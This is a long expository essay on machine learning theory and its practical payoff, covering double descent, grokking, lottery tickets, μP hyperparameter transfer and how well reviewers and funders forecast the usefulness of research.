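Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out what the best λ does in the same kind of model. Let γ₁ to γ_p be the singular values of the training data, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. For p below n, the excess error without a penalty is the average of

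Σ s/γᵢ²

and near the threshold some of the γᵢ are almost zero, so the sum explodes. The best penalty is λ = ps/B. With 100 features and noise a quarter as large as the signal, that is 25. The excess error becomes the average of

Σ s/(γᵢ² + ps/B)

No term in this sum can be larger than B/p, and there are p terms, so the total can't exceed B. A model that ignored its inputs and always predicted zero would have an excess error of B. At p = n = 100, then, tuning one number brings the expected error down from infinity to no worse than not trying. (The formula also agrees with the table. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, there are 900 directions in which the data don't vary at all, and these contribute B/p each, or 0.90B together.)

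"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" proves that with the best ridge penalty, an extra training example never increases the expected error. In a closely related setup, a larger model never increases it either. The proofs assume independent features of equal variance, and the paper constructs a different dataset on which tuned ridge regression still gets worse with more data. In experiments on convolutional networks, a well-chosen penalty also reduced the double descent peak.

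This explanation is about as secure as any in this field for linear models, but it is still partly an analogy for deep networks. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues suggested that a network at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data and that small errors in the data disrupt it, but they left the full mechanism open. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports the analogy. It reports a peak in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The peak moves with the amount of training data, as it does in models with random features.

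### Why language model curves don't normally show it

OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, reports that the effect appears when people train without early stopping or regularisation, and that the peak is easy to miss without added label noise. In some cases, such as CIFAR-100, networks showed a peak with no added noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) studied the version that depends on training time and found a strong effect in standard-width ResNet18s only when more than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. Someone who trains a medium-sized network for a long time on a small, badly labelled dataset could still run into double descent, but most practitioners have several habits that prevent it.

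Language model developers have another reason not to see the peak, which occurs when a model can only just fit all its training data. They usually train a model on most of its text only about once, which gives it little chance to fit that text exactly. Belkin and colleagues estimated that exactly fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters. Many ImageNet models at the time had fewer, so they would have been to the left of the peak, where the old U-shaped curve still applies.

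The way researchers measure results can also hide double descent. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies training with limited data, reports no double descent and gives two likely reasons. The study recorded the best validation loss reached so far in each run, which has much the same effect as stopping early, and it tested model sizes so far apart that they could have missed a narrow peak. So a smooth scaling curve doesn't prove that no peak exists. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) finds a sharp peak in a simple model that follows scaling laws, and attributes it to fitting without a ridge penalty.

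Double descent may become more relevant if developers have to repeat their data more often. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) already uses it to compare two kinds of language model on limited text. Models that fill in masked passages stayed in the under-parameterised regime over a wider range of sizes than models that predict the next word. Using double descent as a measurement tool in this way doesn't depend on developers running into the peak by accident.

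### What came of studying double descent

Engineers were already acting on the lesson usually drawn from double descent, that a bigger model needn't overfit more. When Belkin and colleagues introduced the curve, they said that best practice was already to choose a network large enough to fit its training data easily. *Deep Double Descent* traces the belief that larger models are better back to work from 2012. The new research explained why the practice could work and gave statisticians a reason to take it seriously, rather than changing what engineers did.

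The double descent curve was already decades old by 2018. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites physics papers from 1989 and 1990 and a 1998 paper called *Regularization by adding redundant features*. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the same historical point and shows that a linear model reproduces the effect. This history suggests that someone would have rediscovered the curve around 2018 anyway, because large networks had made the question hard to avoid. It also shows that a correct result can go almost unnoticed for three decades when nobody has a pressing reason to use it.

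Jeffares and van der Schaar also list benign overfitting, the finding that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Theorists have worked out conditions under which this happens in linear regression. Again, it is unclear whether double descent was necessary for this work. Belkin, Hsu and Xu name three other groups whose papers on closely related regression problems appeared at the same time, and experiments from 2016 had already shown that ordinary networks can fit completely random labels.

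The complexity measures depend more directly on the phenomenon. Effective model complexity helps predict where the peak will be, but an engineer would have to train on datasets of many sizes to find it. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite another measure, from Jeffares's earlier work, of how a model's complexity on training data diverges from its complexity on new data. They count this measure under both double descent and grokking. They also mention a rule for giving different layers different learning rates, but cite no evidence that people outside the field have adopted it.

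| By-product of double descent | How far it got | Would it probably have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in very large models | Practice, but engineers had it first | Yes |
| Benign overfitting | Other research | Yes, since several groups were close to it |
| Complexity measures | Other research | Not in this form |
| Layer-wise learning rates | A published method | Unclear |

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which is about training language models when text is scarcer than computing power, cites both *Deep Double Descent* and the paper on optimal regularisation. One would hope to see the theory used on this kind of problem, but the citations don't establish that the work needed it. People tuned regularisation long before anyone proved that it removes the double descent peak.

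### Grokking in the original experiments

Power and colleagues trained a small Transformer on half of all the possible equations for division modulo 97. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on those equations in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

They chose the settings of this run to show how late the improvement can come. The long delay was typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the rule, and with more data the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. On another task, composing rearrangements of five objects, they measured how training time changed with the amount of data. When the network trained on 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point made training take 40–50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes training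 five to eight times longer. For one of their formulas, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the equations.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" compared several changes to training and found that weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, helped most. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed to generalize compared with most of the alternatives.

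### How the network adds, and when it learns to

Nanda and colleagues gave the most complete account of what happens during the delay, using their network that adds modulo 113. The network they analysed in detail relies on five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add a and b, it goes through three steps:

1. It converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, wa or wb, for each frequency.
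2. It multiplies and combines these to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for sines.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score that is a sum of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)), and picks the highest.

For the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. If they count equally, the total is 5, while the answer that is one too high gets about −2. A single frequency would separate the two answers much less clearly, with scores of 1 and 0.71 for k = 14. The five-cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's real output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's, the test loss fell to about a fifth of its original value.

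They then went back through training with two progress measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output, to measure how well the addition method worked on its own. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and checked how well the network still did on its training examples, which shows how much it depended on memorised answers.

During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it developed a general method for addition, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed low because the memorised answers were still interfering. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which need larger parameters than the general method, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply.

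### Rival explanations of the delay

This is strong evidence about one network, but it is less clear that weight decay explains grokking in general. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks never grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Noise from small training batches may have had a similar effect there. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay, and finds that whether and when it groks depends jointly on the starting parameters, the strength of the signal, the regularisation and the number of examples per dimension.

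Other researchers explain grokking by the shape of the loss. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes it to a mismatch between the training and test losses as functions of the parameters, so that a network can reach low training loss long before it reaches low test loss. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) develops a similar idea and tests it in a way that a narrow ad hoc hypothesis would not allow, by using it to find cases in the original experimental setup where grokking doesn't occur. Several signs that people commonly associate with grokking turn out not to be enough to predict it.

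Proofs about grokking came late. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) notes that earlier explanations had stopped short of a rigorous end-to-end result, and proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, the same model that explains the disappearance of the double-descent peak. Two months later, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still described the length of the delay as an open question and proposed a law for it, and *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) called existing studies "primarily descriptive rather than predictive". After more than four years of work, researchers have a very good account of grokking in one example and several partial theories of the other cases.

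### Does grokking happen in language model training?

Jeffares and van der Schaar treat grokking as mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets, and *Omnigrok* fits that view. It reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect is weaker and the networks start with larger weights than usual.

Two studies have since looked for grokking in language model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became and stayed low. They then fine-tuned each version briefly and tested it on mathematics, coding and other questions. The model memorised different groups of text at different times, and its scores on related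 questions rose later, often much later for harder material. The researchers call this local grokking. But they state that the original kind, in which a model memorises most of its data and then improves on most test questions together, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

Even the local version is uncertain. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining caused the improvement. They also object that Li and colleagues had no held-out text to compare with the training text. The grouping is a further problem, because Li and colleagues sorted test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, so each group's score was bound to rise around that time. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can have a low loss on text it hasn't yet reached in training,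 which earlier researchers might have called generalisation.

Muckatira and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. For five of six grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first. As a check, they divided the sentences at random into groups of the same sizes a thousand times, and rarely found as long a delay between the groups. The sixth pattern showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis.

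The random groups rule out an effect of group size, but not the possibility that phrases common enough to appear in the training text are also easier. The delay is also modest for grokking, since the whole experiment lasted 2,000 steps, while Power and colleagues found that generalising took around a thousand times as many steps as fitting the data.

The two studies make it harder to insist that delayed generalisation occurs only in toy problems, because something like it may happen one skill at a time. Whether that counts as grokking depends partly on how the term is defined. Neither study overturns the claim that grokking is no practical concern in training large models.

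There is also little reason to bring about grokking deliberately. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied Transformers that learn to combine facts, where grokking often took more than a million training steps. When the training data contained enough examples of combined facts, models that stopped training as soon as they had fitted the data did as well as those trained for longer. Waiting for grokking may still make sense for someone who can't get more data and has spare computing time.

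### What came of studying grokking

| By-product of grokking | How far it got | Would it probably have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress measures | Other research | The general idea, yes |
| The modular addition mechanism | Other research, as a test case for interpretability | Probably not |
| Ways to remove the delay | Grokking research only | No |
| A more stable softmax | A published method with many possible users | Possibly |

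Nanda and colleagues hoped their progress measures would help to anticipate jumps in larger models. They credit the general idea to a 2022 paper by Barak and colleagues on a different learning problem, so the idea didn't depend on grokking. The two measures that Nanda and colleagues developed work only for small networks on one task. Using them also requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so they are better for explaining a jump afterwards than for warning of one. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

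Much of the later work stayed close to the original puzzle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used the addition result to investigate whether different networks learn the same methods. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposed two more progress measures, one suited to addition and the other to multiplication. Networks that multiply had seemed to use a large and messy set of frequencies, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been using the wrong kind of Fourier transform. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one base number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Power and colleagues had pointed out this equivalence in 2022.

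This satisfying result has some value beyond grokking, because a task with a known internal method is a good place to check whether an interpretability technique gives the right answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* calls grokking a key testbed for the field. But even modular addition can mislead people who want a single answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks learn different mechanisms for the same sums under different training settings.

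Li and colleagues' proposal comes closest to the original hope for progress measures. OLMoE sends each input through a few of its many specialised parts, and the routes for different inputs became more alike during training. Li and colleagues suggest tracking this similarity as an indicator of how well a model is generalising, which takes almost no extra compute. It correlated strongly with benchmark scores, and if it holds up it would save developers a lot of testing. However, they had ten checkpoints of one model, and any quantity that drifts steadily during training will tend to correlate with rising scores. The count of prime-valued parameters that Jeffares and van der Schaar invented as a joke passed a similar test. A stronger test would be whether the indicator differs between two models that have trained for equally long but generalise differently.

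Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed the delay in grokking altogether in *Let Me Grok for You*. They first trained a smaller network, then copied its embedding, the layer that converts inputs into numbers, into the larger one. They proved that this works on a synthetic task and found that it worked in several experiments. The solution is good, but engineers rarely have this problem. Jeffares and van der Schaar have such cases in mind when they warn against trying to resolve these phenomena for their own sake.

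Simon and colleagues list ways theory has begun to help practitioners: scaling laws for deciding how to spend computing power, the transfer of hyperparameters from small models to large ones, some optimisers, and some methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. They don't include double descent or grokking.

The more stable softmax probably has the best chance of being useful outside research on phenomena. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, which can exceed the precision of a computer's arithmetic when the scores are large. Almost every classifier and language model uses softmax, so a better version could be widely used, although Jeffares and van der Schaar cite no production model that has adopted this one. People who train networks with low-precision numbers might have found the same weakness anyway. But grokking experiments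 may have made it much easier to notice, because they keep training a network long after it has fitted its data perfectly, which engineers seldom do.

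## Whether usefulness can be predicted

Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to choose which theories to pursue by their expected usefulness. This only works if people can at least roughly predict which theories will be useful. Two lines of research active around 2018 show how hard this can be. The lottery ticket hypothesis raised hopes of training networks with less compute, but these were never met. Infinitely wide networks can't be built, yet the theory about them gave engineers a less compute-intensive way to tune large language models.

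### The promise of lottery tickets

Engineers have known since the 1980s that they can prune a trained network, deleting many of its weights (the parameters on the connections between its units), with little loss of accuracy. Pruning reduces the computation needed to run the network but not to train it, because it happens after training. Training the smaller network from scratch would take less computation, but such networks usually ended up less accurate.

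Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that a pruned network can train well from the start if each surviving weight goes back to the random value it had at the beginning. Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, works like this:

1. Give every weight a random starting value and keep a copy of these values.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
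4. Reset the surviving weights to their values from step 1.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Finding this "winning ticket" takes ten full training runs, not counting the run that trains the ticket.

In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights still matched the full network. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random values, the 21% network took about two and a half times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. So both the choice of connections and their original starting values mattered.

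Frankle and Carbin hoped to design training schemes that would find winning tickets and prune "as early as possible", and to learn why large networks are easier to train than small ones. In *Jonathan Frankle*, an April 2023 episode of Gradient Dissent, Frankle told Lukas Biewald that the scientific question had attracted him most, but that he had also envied the MIT labs that had graphics processors when his did not. Because the project sought both practical use and understanding, it belonged in what Stokes called Pasteur's quadrant.

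The procedure couldn't deliver the savings by itself. Suppose hardware could skip every deleted weight, so that training a network with 80% of its weights cost 80% as much. The ten rounds would then cost

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5

full trainings, and each later training of the ticket would save about 0.9 of one. Someone would have to train the ticket five times to break even. This might be worthwhile if one ticket worked for many tasks, which Frankle and Carbin thought possible, but not for a model that a company trains once. To save money on a single training run, researchers had to find the ticket without training the full network first.

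### Why finding tickets early failed

Large networks were the first difficulty. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and reset it to its starting values. It reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% they got by removing weights at random. They found a partial remedy in resetting the weights to their values from early in training instead.

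They also worked out when this succeeds. They copied a network partway through training, finished training both copies with the data in different random orders, and blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If the blends made no more errors than the two finished networks, the order of the data no longer affected where training ended up in any important way. Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they passed this test. The full ResNet-50 didn't pass until about 20% of the way through training. For large networks, there is therefore strong evidence only for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the full network trains for a while before the ticket appears.

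Other researchers tried to choose which weights to remove before any training. They scored each weight by, for example, how strongly it affected the loss at the start, and removed those with the lowest scores. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared three such methods with removing the smallest starting weights. All four usually did better than random removal, but none matched pruning after training. On VGG-16, the best of them could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 93% for pruning after training. On ResNet-50, they kept full accuracy only when so few weights were removed that random removal worked just as well.

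To find out why, the researchers shuffled which weights each method removed, without changing how many it removed from each layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. This suggests the methods were useful for setting roughly how much to remove from each layer, but not for choosing individual weights. The same shuffle lowers the accuracy of a network pruned after training, where the choice of weights matters.

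Hardware would have limited even a perfect method. Iterative magnitude pruning leaves gaps scattered irregularly through the network, and ordinary processors are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers, so they save little time by skipping a few. Frankle and Carbin noted this limit in the original paper. Some specialised chips can exploit irregular gaps, but Frankle told Biewald that few people had access to them.

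He called the attempt at efficiency "a bit of a swing and a miss", but maintained that the work had succeeded as science. By October 2023 he was blunter. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote him as saying, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets." He had by then become chief scientist at MosaicML, a company that looked for cheaper ways to train networks on hardware people already had. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open problems.

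### What pruning research kept

Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the lottery ticket hypothesis with shaping methods for pruning during and after training. They also say the intuition that a small share of the weights matters most came from it. Engineers use that intuition when they store a model's numbers at lower precision or fine-tune only a few of its parameters.

Some of this credit seems generous. Pruning after training is decades older than the hypothesis, and people could have noticed without it that some weights matter more than others. The list also includes FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up one part of a Transformer. Its main version is faster because it uses memory better, and it gives exactly the same result as the ordinary computation, so it doesn't depend on finding a special subset of weights.

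The project's clearest contribution to other research is a set of experimental methods. Resetting, reinitialising and shuffling weights are easy ways to test whether a pruning method captures any information about particular connections. The blending test can also be used on networks that nobody intends to prune. These methods came from the part of the project meant to improve understanding.

### A theory of networks nobody can build

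The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer, meaning each layer between the input and the output. Theorists study what happens as the width goes to infinity because the mathematics gets simpler. Simon and colleagues compare this limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles and then apply to real gases.

Early results on infinitely wide networks gave little reason to expect practical help. Theorists first studied these networks before training and found that the starting weights had to shrink like 1/√width to keep the signals inside the network from exploding. They then found that each weight barely moves during training. Together, these small changes alter the output a lot, but the hidden layers' responses to an input hardly change. This "lazy regime" is convenient for proofs, but it leaves out feature learning, the process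 by which a real network develops its own internal descriptions of the data.

Several groups then found that the problem came from how they had taken the limit. If the weights of the final layer shrink like 1/width instead, the earlier layers have to change more to affect the output, so the network does learn features. By 2021, theorists had extended this idea to networks of any depth and collected the necessary scaling factors into a recipe called the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. It sets the size of the starting weights and the learning rate (the step size) for each type of layer, so that every layer learns at a similar pace however wide the network is.

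Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Tensor Programs V* that if training behaves the same way at every width, the best learning rate for a narrow network should also be the best for a wide one. This allows engineers to transfer hyperparameters from small models to large ones. Yang and colleagues described this transfer as the first major practical payoff of the theory developed in the series' earlier papers.

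### How the learning rate depends on width

A hidden unit in a network of width n adds up n incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only like √n. Initial weights of size 1/√n keep the sum about the same size as n grows.

An update is different because it depends on the same signals it will later be multiplied by. Its n contributions tend to push in the same direction, so their sum grows like n. With Adam, a common training algorithm that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, the hidden layers therefore need a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to width:

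η_wide = η_narrow × (n_narrow / n_wide)

Suppose the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.004 at a width of 256. At a width of 4,096 the network is 16 times wider, so the rate should be 0.004/16 = 0.00025. An engineer who kept 0.004 would make the hidden layers change about 16 times too much at each step.

Dividing every learning rate by 16 would also be a mistake. The layer that turns words into numbers looks up one row of weights for each word and doesn't add up n signals, so its rate should stay the same. If it is also divided by 16, a very wide model hardly learns its word representations. This is why the theory was more helpful than a rule of thumb about lowering the learning rate for bigger models.

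Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted roughly tenfold as they widened it from 256 to 8,192 units with the standard parametrization, but stayed the same under μP. In their most careful comparison, on a translation model, they gave each approach the same computing budget and repeated the whole search 25 times. Tuning a model a quarter as wide and copying its settings to the full model under μP gave a median translation score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. When they copied the settings without μP, training broke down.

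### The GPT-3-sized test

They then tried the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They tuned a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then copied its settings to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The resulting model beat the published 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most of the tests they highlighted and was comparable to the published model twice its size.

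This comparison is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues retrained the original model as a baseline, but later discovered that they had given it a different method for tracking the positions of words. They had also trained their own model, but not the baseline, with higher-precision arithmetic to stop it from breaking down. These differences may account for some of the gap in validation loss, which was 1.98 for their model and 2.03 for the baseline. Regardless of the comparison, the search took little compute, and few companies could afford to tune a model of that size directly.

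### Use and limits since 2022

μP has spread well beyond the people who developed it. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several openly documented language models that use variants of it, including models from Falcon and Cohere. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, which may be similar, and configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP. This is downstream value by any reasonable definition.

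But Kosson and colleagues also found that the theory explains the method's success less well than people had assumed. They looked at how much a layer's output changes at each step, relative to its current size:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio measures how much more closely the weight updates line up with the incoming signals than the weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows like √width, so a network 16 times wider needs relative weight changes four times smaller. In one set of language-model experiments, the ratio grew this way only briefly at the start of training. It soon fell to about 1 at every width, after which wide and narrow networks needed the same relative changes.

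With the usual version of weight decay, the relative change in the weights eventually settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If an engineer divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, the relative changes shrink fourfold, as μP prescribes. If the engineer also multiplies λ by 16, the relative changes stay the same. Several groups had already found by experiment that learning rates transfer well only when λ is increased in this way. Kosson and colleagues concluded that weight decay cancels μP's scaling for most of training. μP still makes the start of training gentler, but they could largely reproduce that benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning.

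An entirely empirical method has also done better in one large test. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of up to three billion parameters at various learning rates and fitted a formula to the best ones:

η = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

Here N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. According to this formula, doubling the model size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. Models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained using the formula on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), both scored higher on exam-style questions than models whose settings came from an extended version of μP. Giving different parts of the network their own learning rates brought no significant benefit over a single well-chosen one, which counts against a main reason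 for using μP.

The test covered one family of models, in which each input uses only some of the parameters. The extended μP recipe combined rules from several papers, so a weakness in any of them could have hurt its results. Obtaining the formula also took a lot of compute, since the smaller models each trained on about 120 billion tokens. Even so, the formula gives someone choosing a method in 2026 a real alternative to the theoretical one.

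*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits a paper from the same year with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, and that proof covers only linear networks. The method is useful only if the best settings stop changing with width long before the model's performance does, and Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't explain why this happens. So infinite-width theory led people to a valuable method, but a sceptical reviewer in 2022 could have pointed out that nobody had proved it should work.

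### What someone could have foreseen

A funder who ranked these two projects by expected usefulness in 2018 would probably have chosen the lottery ticket hypothesis. It came with a plausible plan for reducing the large expense of training networks, while the theorists were studying a limit in which networks don't learn features.

We can't estimate how often such forecasts fail from two histories picked for their contrast, but the histories do suggest that forecasts improve as a project goes along. By 2020 the shuffling experiment had given people good reason to expect less from pruning before training. By 2021 theorists had a recipe that kept every layer learning at any width, and from there it was a fairly short step to ask whether the best learning rate also stayed the same across widths. A funder who pays in stages can use these later forecasts, but a student choosing a thesis topic has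 to rely much more on the first guess.

Jeffares and van der Schaar answer such doubts by arguing that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one. They point out that funding bodies already try to direct money to research that is likely to have an impact, and that researchers choose between questions all the time. This shows that people make forecasts, but not that the forecasts are any good. The argument is still plausible, since it only requires people to do slightly better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on what they do with the forecast.

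### When a noisy forecast helps

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 proposed projects would turn out to be valuable. A forecast flags 60% of those 100 and 30% of the other 900.

| | Valuable | Not valuable | Share valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 630 | 6% |

A flagged project is three times as likely to be valuable as an unflagged one. But more than four-fifths of flagged projects still fail, and a funder who supports only flagged projects misses 40% of the valuable ones.

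This is a good trade when money is tight. A funder who can afford 330 projects would get about 33 valuable ones by choosing at random and 60 by following the forecast. If the funder can afford all 1,000, the choice depends on how much a success is worth. The flagged projects pay for themselves if one success is worth more than 5.5 times the cost of a project (330/60), and the others if it is worth more than about 17 times (670/40). Between these two values, the funder should support only the flagged projects. Above the higher value, it should support the others too, even though 94% of them will fail.

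So far every success has had the same value. Suppose instead that one of the 100 valuable projects is worth 1,000 times as much as each of the others, and that it looks so remote from practice that the forecast has only a 10% chance of flagging it. The funder can still afford 330 projects:

| How the funder chooses | Expected ordinary successes | Chance of funding the big one | Expected total value |
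|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged projects only | 59 | 10% | 159 |
| 330 at random | 33 | 33% | 363 |
| 230 flagged, 100 of the others | 47 | 20% | 251 |

Choosing at random now does more than twice as well as following the forecast, even though the forecast is still much better than chance at identifying valuable projects. If it flagged the big project 60% of the time, like the others, following it would again be the best policy. Jeffares and van der Schaar are right that noisy and random are different, but a forecast can also be biased, and one that tends to miss the projects that matter most can be worse than no forecast.

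The example shows that research funders need to know whether their forecasts miss very large successes more often than small ones, and how much of a field's total value comes from those large successes. It doesn't show that funders should draw lots. The last row of the table is a compromise for someone who doesn't know these things, giving up about 12 ordinary successes to double the chance of funding the big one. A student with one thesis to write might still reasonably prefer a flagged project because it has a better chance of a modest success.

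### How well experts forecast

The best evidence from machine learning concerns finished papers, which should be easier to judge than proposals. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme, sent about a tenth of the conference's submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. If each had picked its target of 22.5% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). The committees did better than chance, but each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted.

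In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) checked how often these submissions had been cited. Among the rejected papers, most of which they could trace to later publications elsewhere, those with higher review scores tended to have more citations. Among the accepted papers, they found no correlation between review scores and citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones.

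Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are an imperfect measure of downstream value. Still, this is the type of error that the second table illustrates. Reviewers who can reject weak work but can't tell a solid paper from an outstanding one will do little to find the rare projects that matter most.

The organisers of NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with many more papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the accepted list would have changed if the process had been run again. The analysis suggested that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary, because the committees would have to make finer distinctions among the strongest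 work.

Studies of grants come closer to forecasting, since reviewers score a proposal before anyone has done the research. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. After they controlled for applicants' track records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents building on the work. The patent figure is especially relevant because a patent is closer to practical use than a citation is.

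Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They found that among the 102,740 grants reviewers had placed in the top 20%, the scores did little to separate more productive projects from less productive ones. The two results are compatible because scores carry some information across a wide range of proposals, but not much among the strong ones. When a funder can support only one application in ten, most of the difficult decisions are among strong proposals.

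Biomedical panels may be better or worse forecasters than deep learning researchers, and neither reviewers nor panels were asked exactly the question that Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to ask themselves. Their proposal for preregistration offers an easy way to test how well researchers can answer it. Researchers could add a sentence to each preregistered plan saying who they expect to use the result and by when, and someone could check a few hundred of these predictions five years later.

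## The case for seeking understanding without a stated use

Some researchers think people should choose questions for what the answers would explain, and that having to predict how the answers will be used gets in the way. Four arguments support this view, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that discoveries may be impossible to plan. The second is that demanding a plan may put people off the most important problems. The third is that understanding may outlast the models it came from, while methods found by trial and error stop working. The fourth is that theory may eventually help engineers, even though it usually arrives after the engineering.

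### Discoveries nobody planned

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, gave the best-known version of the first argument in a 1939 essay, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. He recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi, for radio. Flexner replied that Marconi had only taken the last step. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations for electric and magnetic fields, Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves those equations predict, and neither had cared whether his work was useful. Flexner thought someone else would have built the device if Marconi hadn't.

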